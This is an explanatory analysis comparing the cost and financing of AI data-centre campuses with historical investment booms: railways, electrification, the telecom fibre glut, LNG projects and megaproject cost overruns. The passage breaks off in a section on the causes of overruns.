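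British railways earned £2,499 per mile in 1845. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter as the new lines opened, and it did not return to that level until 1856. The track was still in good condition by then, so it could carry the traffic that eventually arrived. Servers that last about six years would need replacing before such a recovery was complete, so AI companies need customers much sooner. Short server lives do help companies that survive a crash, because surplus computing capacity disappears within a few years if nobody replaces it, while surplus track can hold down prices for decades.

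## How do electrification and the 1990s telecom boom compare in scale and outcome?

American electric utilities invested about 0.8 percent of national output a year in the mid-1920s, and telecom carriers invested 1.15 percent in 2000, their peak year. Both shares are well below the 2.2 percent that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. The carriers' peak is close to the middle estimate for AI spending inside the United States, which is 1.3 percent. Customers eventually used both networks heavily, but many of the companies that borrowed to build or buy them went bankrupt.

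### What electric utilities invested

Ulmer estimated yearly investment by private electric utilities as well as by railroads. His figures for years before 1921 rely on censuses taken every five years, so five-year totals are more reliable than single-year figures. The shares below are his investment figures divided by GNP from the Census Bureau's historical statistics.

| Period | Average yearly investment ($ million) | Share of GNP |
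|---|---|---|
| 1908–1912 | 205 | 0.60% |
| 1913–1917 | 171 | 0.38% |
| 1918–1922 | 243 | 0.31% |
| 1923–1927 | 715 | 0.79% |
| 1928–1932 | 564 | 0.66% |

The highest single year of the 1920s was 1924, when utilities invested $792 million, or 0.93 percent of GNP.

These figures cover only what private utilities spent on power stations, lines and equipment. They exclude city-owned utilities, which had about 5 percent of generating capacity in 1910, and the power plants that factories, hotels and electric railways built for themselves, which had more than 40 percent. They also exclude the motors and wiring that customers installed in factories and homes. Electrification as a whole therefore cost a good deal more than the table shows. If all this other spending equaled that of the private utilities, the share for 1923–1927 would be about 1.6 percent.

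Electrical equipment lasted much longer than AI servers do. Ulmer assumed that equipment installed before 1901 lasted 17 years on average and that equipment installed from 1920 on lasted 37. In the 1920s, 60 percent of the utilities' spending added to their stock of equipment, and the rest made up for wear on existing equipment.

### Regulated monopoly and holding company debt

Two power companies on one street need two sets of poles and wires, so competition is wasteful. From 1907 on, state governments increasingly gave one company the exclusive right to serve an area and set up commissions to control its prices. The commissions usually allowed prices that covered the company's costs plus a fair return on the value of its assets. Lenders liked this arrangement because no competitor could take the company's customers.

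The arrangement also rewarded companies for exaggerating what their assets had cost. Ulmer concluded from later federal investigations that about 16 percent of the value on the utilities' books was inflated. A company that had spent $84 million could show assets of $100 million. At an allowed return of 7 percent, it would earn $7 million a year instead of $5.9 million.

Holding companies, which owned shares in other companies instead of power plants, bought up local utilities and borrowed heavily to do so. An invented example shows how the debt accumulated:

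| Company | Assets | Borrowed | Shareholders' money | Yearly income | Interest | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local utility | $100 million | $60 million at 5% | $40 million | $6.00 million | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
| First holding company | $40 million | $24 million at 6% | $16 million | $3.00 million | $1.44 million | $1.56 million |
| Second holding company | $16 million | $10 million at 6% | $6 million | $1.56 million | $0.60 million | $0.96 million |

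The shareholders of the second holding company control $100 million of assets with $6 million and earn 16 percent a year. But if the utility's income falls by 16 percent, they earn nothing. If it falls further, the second holding company cannot pay its interest, although the utility still can.

Samuel Insull, a former assistant to Thomas Edison, built one of the largest of these groups from Chicago. His main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932 because it could not repay debts coming due. Many small investors lost their savings, but most of the local utilities stayed solvent and kept supplying electricity. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud in 1934.

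The Public Utility Holding Company Act followed in 1935. It put holding companies under federal supervision, banned structures with many layers of them, and required most groups to shrink to a single connected regional system. Utility investment had already fallen 83 percent between 1930 and 1933, and from 1932 to 1936 the utilities did not even replace equipment as it wore out.

### Why factory productivity rose decades later

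Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. David and Wright (2003) restate the argument with more evidence in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. For about three decades, growth in manufacturing output exceeded growth in the labor and capital used to produce it by less than 1 percentage point a year. The difference then rose to more than 5 points a year between 1919 and 1929, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

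In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Early electric factories often kept the shafts but turned each section with its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in light single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

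Energy prices were a minor part of this. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites estimates that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, while moving materials took over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. A better layout could therefore save far more than cheaper power. But it usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to scrap factories that still worked. Electricity from utilities also stayed fairly expensive until 1914–1917.

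Later research disputes parts of this account. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) finds that labor productivity rose quickly once electricity arrived. Damron compares the same North Carolina textile mills before and after they electrified and also finds clear gains in output and productivity. The share of the state's textile producers using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926.

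If most factories waited to electrify, the national figures could rise slowly even though each factory gained quickly once it switched. Damron's evidence suggests that most did wait. Water-powered mills were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, which suggests that owners held on to existing equipment. Corporations switched more often than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. A hydroelectric plant helped only if it was within about 30 kilometers. These findings weaken the idea that factories spent decades learning how to use electricity, but support David's point about old equipment.

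Electricity's share of the 1920s surge is also uncertain. According to Damron, the main estimates for manufacturing range from a quarter to a half. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) rejects the claim that spillovers from electricity drove productivity growth in the wider economy. David and Wright themselves attribute part of the surge to the end of mass immigration. Hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, so employers had a strong reason to use labor more efficiently.

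Utilities found customers before the surge in productivity, as electricity's share of factory power rose from under 10 percent in 1900 to just over 50 percent in 1919. An AI company's sales could likewise grow for years while national productivity barely changes.

### What telecom carriers spent

Telecom carriers are the companies that run telephone, mobile and internet networks. Their industry association, USTelecom (2019), lists their capital spending by year. The GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

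| Year | Carriers' capital spending ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | 8,073 | 0.68% |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 8,578 | 0.76% |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 9,063 | 0.79% |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 9,631 | 0.95% |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 10,251 | 1.15% |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 10,582 | 1.05% |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 10,929 | 0.66% |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 11,457 | 0.50% |

Mark Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* shows a similar peak but a faster fall, with spending by publicly traded carriers dropping from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. His sample may exaggerate the decline. He notes that government data showed a fall of only 7 percent in 2001, compared with 25 percent for his companies. Carriers' spending has never returned to its old share of GDP. According to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025), they spent $89.6 billion in 2024, about 0.3 percent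 of GDP.

Writers sometimes quote a much larger figure for the same boom because they count all business investment in computers, software and communications equipment. That investment totaled $402 billion in 2000, or 3.9 percent of GDP, and included much of what the carriers bought.

Doms argues that most of this wider investment made sense. He uses a standard formula for the yearly cost of owning a piece of equipment:

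yearly cost = *p* × (*i* + *δ* − *π*),

where *p* is the purchase price, *i* the interest rate, *δ* the loss of value through aging and *π* the yearly change in the price of new equipment. For a $1,000 computer, with interest at 5 percent, aging at 10 percent and prices falling 20 percent a year, the cost is $350. When the same computer sells for $500, the cost is $175, so businesses buy more of them. A Federal Reserve model based on this reasoning predicted average growth of 24.4 percent a year from 1994 to 1998, and actual growth was 25.2 percent.

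Investment rose faster than the model predicted in 1999 and 2000, and the model failed again in the slump that followed. Doms estimates that telecom carriers accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in technology investment in 2001. McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, attributes the surge of 2000 to overly optimistic profit expectations in communications.

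### Why the carriers built too much

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the established companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Dozens of new local carriers raised money on this basis, but by 2002 their capital spending had fallen nearly 80 percent from its peak.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, blames federal regulators for crowding too many firms into the market. That is plausible for local carriers, but the largest rise and fall in spending were among the builders of long-distance fiber networks, who did not depend on cheap access to local lines. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, treat changes in regulation and technology as joint causes because together they made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

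Long-distance carriers planned for demand that never came. The head of Level 3, one of the largest, said that internet traffic would double every three to four months. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, according to research by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko. After that it roughly doubled every year. Over four years, traffic that doubles every four months grows about 4,100-fold, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every year.

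Meanwhile, dense wavelength division multiplexing let each fiber carry far more data by sending many colors of light down one strand, each with its own data stream. In 1996 the best systems sent eight streams of 2.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 20 gigabits per second. By 2000 they sent 160 streams, or 400 gigabits per second. Carriers could upgrade fiber already in the ground by changing the equipment at its ends.

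Fiber routes also grew 2.2 times longer, from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Together with the twentyfold improvement in optics, this could have increased capacity about 45-fold, nearly three times as much as traffic grew. The estimate would be higher if it included the extra strands in each new cable. Carriers laid many spare strands because adding them to an open trench costs little compared with digging again, so some unused fiber was sensible planning.

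Parallel networks were harder to justify. Chicago and Minneapolis were each served by twenty long-distance carriers, up from about five each in 1990. A consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that companies in Washington, D.C., were laying fiber next to lines another company had buried the month before.

Some of the duplication was only apparent, because carriers often leased or swapped capacity and several could advertise the same cable as part of their own national network. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates these shared miles from the miles each carrier owned, and finds excessive entry in swaps and leases but not in construction. The problem may therefore have been less that carriers built too much than that too many of them expected to profit from the same routes.

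### Supplier loans and the crash

Equipment makers helped pay for the boom by lending customers money to buy their products, a practice called vendor financing. The supplier reports the sale immediately but loses the money if the customer later fails. Lucent, the largest American telecom equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in credit by late 2000, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. It had offered up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, a new local carrier that went bankrupt in April 2001.

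Supplier loans made the bust worse because when a carrier failed, the equipment maker that had lent to it lost both the loan and future orders. Other suppliers lost money on acquisitions. JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, reported a loss of more than $50 billion for its 2001 fiscal year, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought with its own expensive shares.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to accounting fraud, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Estimates from the early 2000s of the share of long-distance fiber in use were commonly below 5 percent. The figure depends on the method, because a strand carrying one color of light is in use even though most of its potential capacity is not.

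New owners bought the networks cheaply. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing in 2003, and Level 3 bought the whole company in 2011. Verizon took over what remained of WorldCom in 2006. The discount was even steeper for Iridium. According to the Australian research firm Caslon, its owners had invested about $6 billion in telephone satellites before new investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million. Internet companies and their customers later benefited from cheap long-distance capacity, much as shippers had from bankrupt railroads.

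### The case that AI will repeat the telecom bust

AI suppliers are again financing their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a preliminary plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The $100 billion was equal to about three quarters of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, although Nvidia would have spread the money over several years. Nvidia also agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, could not sell to others. In October 2025 AMD, a rival chip designer, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough of its chips and AMD's share price rose.

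Unlike Lucent's, most of these arrangements involve shares rather than loans. OpenAI does not owe Nvidia interest, so a bad year would not force it to default on Nvidia. But a supplier's money still makes demand look stronger than customers could fund on their own, and if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both sales and the value of its investment at once.

Borrowing and long contracts, such as Meta's future leases and Anthropic's computing commitments, add to the risk. Cloud companies buy chips and buildings partly because of these contracts. If one large AI developer could not pay, the capacity it had reserved would come onto the market all at once.

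Better software lets existing AI chips do more work, much as better optics at the ends of a fiber let it carry more data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If demand for AI grew more slowly than efficiency, developers would need fewer chips.

### The reply that AI capacity is in use

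The main difference from telecom is that AI companies are using the chips they have. A carrier could leave fiber unused for years at little cost, but an idle chip loses value quickly, so companies rarely install one without work for it to do. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 suggests that capacity was scarce.

OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is its current rate of sales extended over a full year, has grown along with its capacity. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, published the figures in January 2026.

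| End of year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Anthropic's spending on computing has also risen steeply. But investors fund part of what AI developers spend, so this spending is weaker evidence of lasting demand than developers' sales to their own customers.

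Whether $10.5 billion per gigawatt is enough depends mainly on how long the servers last. For a one-gigawatt data center that costs $38 billion, the yearly costs are approximately:

- servers, at 65 percent of the price over six years: $4.1 billion
- buildings and power equipment, at 35 percent over an assumed 20 years: $0.7 billion
- electricity and other running costs: $0.9 billion
- interest on the full price at an assumed 6 percent: $2.3 billion

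The total is $8.0 billion, which leaves about $2.5 billion for researchers, sales staff and profit. If servers last only four years, the total rises to $10.0 billion and only about $0.5 billion is left. OpenAI's capacity can therefore be fully in use without being clearly profitable.

The largest AI spenders are also much stronger financially than the failed carriers were. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have profitable older businesses, while Global Crossing and Winstar depended on networks that few people used yet. A slump in AI would probably hurt the four companies' shareholders before it threatened their lenders, but Oracle, CoreWeave and the AI developers have less to fall back on.

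Full use today does not rule out a glut later, because companies order capacity years ahead. Internet capacity was also scarce in 1996, when carriers began planning the networks that stood empty in 2001. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a year of worldwide AI spending at $1 trillion would add about 26 gigawatts to the 29.6 that existed in late 2025. AI revenue would then have to grow by nearly 90 percent to keep revenue per gigawatt from falling. OpenAI's revenue tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so such growth is possible, but the whole industry would have to achieve it. If industry revenue grew by only 40 percent, revenue per gigawatt would fall by about a quarter. At OpenAI's figures, that would leave about $7.8 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than the yearly cost even if servers last six years.

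## How do AI campuses compare with chip factories, gas terminals and oil projects?

No AI campus operating in December 2026 has cost as much as Gorgon, a gas project in Western Australia that Chevron and its partners built for about $74 billion in 2025 dollars. The most expensive, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has cost roughly $47 billion. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should pass Gorgon's cost in 2028 if the company builds what it has planned, and Meta has announced a site in Louisiana that could cost more than three times as much as Gorgon.

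### The most expensive industrial sites

The table gives each finished project's reported cost in 2025 dollars, converted using the US GDP deflator for the middle year of construction. LNG (liquefied natural gas) is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

| Site | Main owners | Construction | Reported cost | Cost in 2025 dollars | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Built** | | | | | |
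| Gorgon gas and LNG, Australia | Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell | 2009–2017 | $54 billion | $74 billion | over 40 years |
| Kashagan oil field, first phase, Kazakhstan | Eni, ExxonMobil, Shell, TotalEnergies, KazMunayGas | 2004–2016 | about $50 billion | $72 billion | several decades |
| Ichthys gas and LNG, Australia | Inpex, TotalEnergies | 2012–2018 | about $40 billion | $53 billion | 40 years |
| Vogtle nuclear units 3 and 4, Georgia | Georgia Power and three public or cooperative utilities | 2009–2024 | about $35 billion | $45 billion | 60–80 years |
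| Sabine Pass LNG terminal, Louisiana | Cheniere | 2012–2022 | about $20 billion | $26 billion | over 30 years |
| **Under construction** | | | | | |
| Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, England | EDF, China General Nuclear | 2016 to about 2030 | £31–35 billion (2015 prices) | $55–65 billion | 60 years |
| **Partly built, mostly announced** | | | | | |
| TSMC chip factories, Arizona | TSMC | 2021 into the 2030s | $165 billion | $165 billion | about 5 years for machines, longer for buildings |

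These totals are not strictly comparable. Vogtle's total includes interest during construction, while EDF's estimate for Hinkley Point C excludes it. Gorgon's total covers offshore wells, pipelines and a power station as well as the LNG plant.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began production at its first Arizona factory in late 2024. Its $165 billion plan, announced in 2025, also covers five more factories, two packaging plants and a research center. Samsung's chip complex at Pyeongtaek in South Korea may already rival Gorgon in cost. Press estimates put each of its first three production lines at about 30 trillion won, or roughly $25 billion.

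### What one gigawatt of AI capacity costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* breaks the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt into $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections. That gigawatt is IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. A site needs 20 to 40 percent more capacity for cooling and other overheads, so a gigawatt of total site capacity costs closer to $30 billion.

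The price of a single rack, a cabinet holding 72 Nvidia chips, allows a finer breakdown. A rack needs about 150 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power about 6,650 of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that a large cloud company pays about $3.1 million for the servers in each rack and another $0.8 million for networking and storage. For power and cooling equipment, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives shares from Bernstein, an investment research firm. Applying those shares to the $38 billion gives this rough division:

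| Component | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, mostly AI chips | $20.6 billion | 54% |
| Networking and storage | $5.3 billion | 14% |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | $5.7 billion | 15% |
| Cooling | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| Building, land and everything else | $4.9 billion | 13% |
| Total | $38 billion | 100% |

Other estimates of the total differ by billions of dollars. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* used $30 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI itself used $44 billion in November 2025.

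Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the largest that any company has both announced and started building. At Epoch AI's rates, its planned 5 gigawatts would cost:

- building, land and utility connections: 5 × $12 billion = $60 billion
- servers and networking: 5 × $26 billion = $130 billion
- total: $190 billion

Meta has committed "more than $50 billion" to its Hyperion campus, up from $10 billion in 2024 and $27 billion in 2025. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this excludes chips, which together with related items raise the total to $250 billion. Meta's own figure is therefore consistent with the $60 billion above. The Bloomberg total implies about $40 billion of hardware per gigawatt, 50% more than Epoch AI assumes. Part of the gap could be replacement servers, since the campus is due to be finished in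 2036 (李, *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*) and the first servers will be old by then. Meta has not confirmed the $250 billion (The National CIO Review, *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center to More Than $50 Billion*).

Neither total appears to include the power stations. The Next Web reports that the utility Entergy will build the ten gas-fired plants Hyperion needs, with a combined capacity of more than 7 gigawatts. At an assumed $2.5 billion per gigawatt, they would add about $18 billion, a little under a tenth of the $190 billion.

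Company announcements for other campuses also seem to leave out the chips. Microsoft put the cost of its first Wisconsin data center at $3.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to invest $4B to build second data center facility in Wisconsin* (2025). Epoch AI estimates the same building's cost at $14.0 billion, including about $4.4 billion for construction. Amazon put the cost of its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $11 billion, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). That is about what the first 16 buildings would cost without servers at Epoch AI's construction rate. Comparing such announcements with the full cost of a gas project understates the cost of AI campuses by a factor of three or four.

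### The largest AI campuses in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates each campus's capacity from satellite images, permits and company documents, then multiplies it by a price per gigawatt that is the same for every campus. The costs below are therefore estimates of what the equipment is worth, not records of what the owners paid.

| Campus | Owner of the chips | Operating | Cost of operating part | Planned size | Cost when finished |
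|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | $47 billion | 1,531 MW in 2027 | $58 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | $39 billion | 1,925 MW in 2028 | $73 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | $31 billion | complete | $31 billion |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 MW | $14 billion | 2,263 MW in 2028 | $86 billion |
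| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | none | none | 1,632 MW in 2028 | $62 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | none | none | 1,400 MW | $53 billion |

The table leaves out the rest of Hyperion's 5 gigawatts because Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence yet that the site will reach that capacity. Meta has, however, been buying adjacent farmland for a larger campus, and in March 2026 Entergy applied to build another 4.5 gigawatts of generating capacity for it.

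Gorgon still cost more in total than any operating AI campus, and that ranking would probably survive an error in the capacity estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of its capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would raise the $47 billion estimate for Colossus 2 to $66 billion, still below Gorgon's cost. At the older price of $44 billion per gigawatt, however, the same error would put Colossus 2 slightly above Gorgon.

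The comparison is closer within the United States. Colossus 2 has probably cost about as much as Vogtle, and it may already be the most expensive privately owned site in the country, depending on how much TSMC has spent in Arizona. The Next Web calls Hyperion the most expensive piece of private infrastructure in American history, but that describes the planned campus, no part of which was operating in late 2026.

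The comparison also depends on what counts as one site. Shackelford is 20 kilometers from the first Abilene campus, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, and OpenAI will use both. Epoch AI counts them separately because it generally groups only buildings less than 10 kilometers apart. Together they would cost $84 billion, more than Gorgon, which counts as one project even though its wells are much more than 10 kilometers from its LNG plant.

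AI campuses have already passed Gorgon in spending per year. Gorgon's partners spent an average of about $10 billion a year in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025, which puts average spending on the campus at about $27 billion a year since then. New Carlisle averaged about $15 billion a year and Abilene about $13 billion. AI companies can spend this fast partly because two thirds of the money buys finished hardware, whereas Gorgon's builders had to drill wells and lay pipelines.

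The gas and oil projects were far larger relative to their host economies than Colossus 2 is. Gorgon's $54 billion cost equaled about 3.6 percent of Australia's GDP in 2013, and Kashagan's $50 billion equaled about a third of Kazakhstan's GDP in 2010. Spread over twelve years, Kashagan's cost still equaled nearly 3 percent of Kazakh GDP a year, although much of the money went to foreign suppliers. Colossus 2 has cost 0.14 percent of one year's American GDP.

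### Why a dollar of AI capacity must earn more

A $38 billion AI campus has to bring in more money each year to cover its purchase price than Gorgon does, at almost twice the price. The reason is how quickly servers lose their value. To spread a purchase over its useful life, economists multiply the price by a capital recovery factor:

factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)),

where *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. For a plant that lasts 40 years, an assumed return of 9 percent gives 0.093. The yearly capital costs are then:

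- one-gigawatt AI campus: $26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 = $7.8 billion
- Gorgon: $74 billion × 0.093 = $6.9 billion

Epoch AI estimates that the campus costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff and taxes, close to the $8.0 billion estimated earlier. If the servers lasted only three years, the annual total would rise to about $13 billion.

Construction cost understates the long-run cost of an AI site. Keeping one gigawatt running for 40 years, with new servers every six years and new buildings every 20, would cost almost $200 billion at today's prices. Gas projects also need further investment, such as new wells and compressors as the pressure in the field falls, but much less relative to their original cost. Chip factories are a closer match for AI campuses because most of their cost is also in machines. TSMC writes off its machines in about five years but can keep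 using them much longer to make older kinds of chips for cars and appliances.

### Building in stages

The same construction cost can also overstate how much an AI company puts at risk. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the dates when the campus's eight buildings, each worth about $3.9 billion with its chips, began operating:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
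| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 (estimated) | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The first building was running 16 months after workers started clearing the land. Gorgon shipped its first LNG in March 2016, six and a half years after Chevron approved the project, and by then the partners had spent most of the money. Gorgon has three liquefaction units, so it also started in stages, but even the first unit needed the wells, pipelines and port.

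AI companies have used this flexibility. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025, and by May 2026 it was preparing the site for a new design with nine buildings. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. A company that stops between buildings loses little, particularly if it has not yet ordered the chips.

Owners can also move, sell or rent out chips they no longer want, whereas they can't move a liquefaction plant to another gas field. xAI, for example, rented out its first Colossus site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* values at $12.9 billion. But resale protects an owner only while other companies want chips. In an industry-wide slump, many owners would be selling at once, and their chips would keep losing value while the owners waited for buyers.

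### Gas sales contracts and compute contracts

Companies rarely build an LNG plant before they have sold most of its output. In 2011 the British company BG Group agreed to buy 3.5 million tons of LNG a year from Sabine Pass for 20 years. The price per million British thermal units, a measure of energy, was

price = 1.15 × American gas price + $2.25.

BG could cancel a shipment, but it still owed the $2.25, which came to about $410 million a year. Lenders could count on that income whatever happened to gas prices. When demand collapsed in the pandemic summer of 2020, buyers canceled dozens of American cargoes but still paid the fixed fees. Hinkley Point C has even longer protection, a 35-year guaranteed electricity price that rises with inflation. Kashagan has no comparable guarantee, but it can sell its oil on a world market with many buyers.

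Compute contracts also often require payment whether or not the customer uses the chips, but they are shorter than gas contracts. CoreWeave, the smaller cloud company, said in its 2025 share-sale documents that its contracts typically lasted two to five years. That covers most of a server's useful life, so a compute contract can protect the seller's investment in servers as well as a 20-year gas contract protects a 40-year plant. The buildings and power supply are less well covered. Meta's first lease on the Hyperion buildings runs for only four years, with options to extend. The landlord is a joint venture 80 percent owned by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital. To reassure investors, Meta promised a limited payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the buildings have lost too much value. Its electricity agreement with Entergy lasts 20 years, according to Louisiana Economic Development's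 *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. In Abilene, gentic.news lists a 15-year lease for Oracle, more than twice the life of the servers there.

The projects differ more in their customers. Gorgon's long-term buyers include Japanese utilities that bill millions of households. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, according to the Wall Street Journal. That averages $60 billion a year, three times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, so Oracle's payments depend on OpenAI continuing to grow or raise money.

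Falling computing prices could strain these contracts as well. BG's price moved with the gas market, apart from the fixed fee. If a compute contract fixes the price for five years while a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, the customer is paying about 2.2 times the market price after three years and has a strong reason to renegotiate. In early 2026 rental prices rose instead, and customers who had locked in lower prices earlier gained.

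## Do megaproject overruns and delays predict those of AI clusters?

An AI campus budgeted at $50 billion would cost about $57 billion on average if its chips kept to budget as well as solar farms do, its buildings overran like other large buildings, and its power supply overran like a coal or gas plant. If the chips overran like the average IT project instead, the campus would cost about $81 billion. Past projects don't show which estimate is better, because the largest database of project costs has no category for data centers. Opening dates are easier to check than costs, and several well-known AI sites have missed their planned dates by months.

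### How often large projects miss their targets

Bent Flyvbjerg, of the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues have compiled records of more than 16,000 projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares costs for 11,011 of them in 126 countries. Each comparison is the final cost divided by the estimate when the final decision to build was made, adjusted for inflation. The on-budget column below comes from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, which uses an earlier version of the database.

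| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | Overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 29% | 28% |
| Oil and gas | 116 | 31% | 19% | 20% |
| Coal, oil and gas power plants | 136 | 18% | 44% | 15% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 42% | 10% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 63% | 4% |
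| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 2% |

Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half of projects come in on budget, 8.5 percent come in on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the promised benefits. This is a strict test, since a small miss counts the same as a large one.

Edward Merrow, a consultant who studies oil, chemical and mining projects, used a looser standard. In *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011), he counted a project as a failure if, for example, it ran more than 25 percent over budget or still had serious production problems in its second year. Of 318 projects, 65 percent failed. Merrow mainly blames owners who approve projects before finishing the early engineering.

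### How a few disasters dominate the average

The average IT project overrun of 73 percent is much higher than the typical overrun. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that the median project finished on budget, while the average project cost 1.8 times its budget. In the worst case, a $1,500 software job cost $425,000. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the 18 percent of IT projects that overran by more than half did so by 447 percent on average. If the average overrun for all IT projects is 73 percent, the other 82 percent must have come in about 9 percent under budget on average.

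Statisticians call this a fat tail. A common formula for it is

probability that the cost ratio exceeds *x* = (*x*₀ ÷ *x*)^*α*,

where the cost ratio is final cost divided by budget, *x*₀ is the ratio at which the tail begins, and a smaller *α* means a fatter tail. With an *α* of 2.63, doubling *x* makes such an overrun about six times rarer. With an *α* of 0.97, it makes it only about half as likely. When *α* is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, so one new disaster can shift the average of even a large sample.

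These two values come from the 2026 study, in which Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare "modular natives", projects that repeat a standard unit such as a solar cell, with all other projects. The modular projects overran by an average of 12 percent (*α* = 2.63), and the others by 54 percent (*α* = 0.97).

The test is biased toward the theory, though. Modularity has no accepted measure, so the researchers classified the four project types with the lowest average overruns as modular, which guarantees a gap between the averages. Pipelines also make up 437 of the 612 modular projects. The researchers suggest that data centers may be naturally modular too, but have no data on them yet.

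### Disputes over the causes and the data

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns mainly to biased estimates, made by planners who are too optimistic or who deliberately understate costs to win approval. Long construction adds risk because it leaves more time for things to go wrong. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk of public IT projects.

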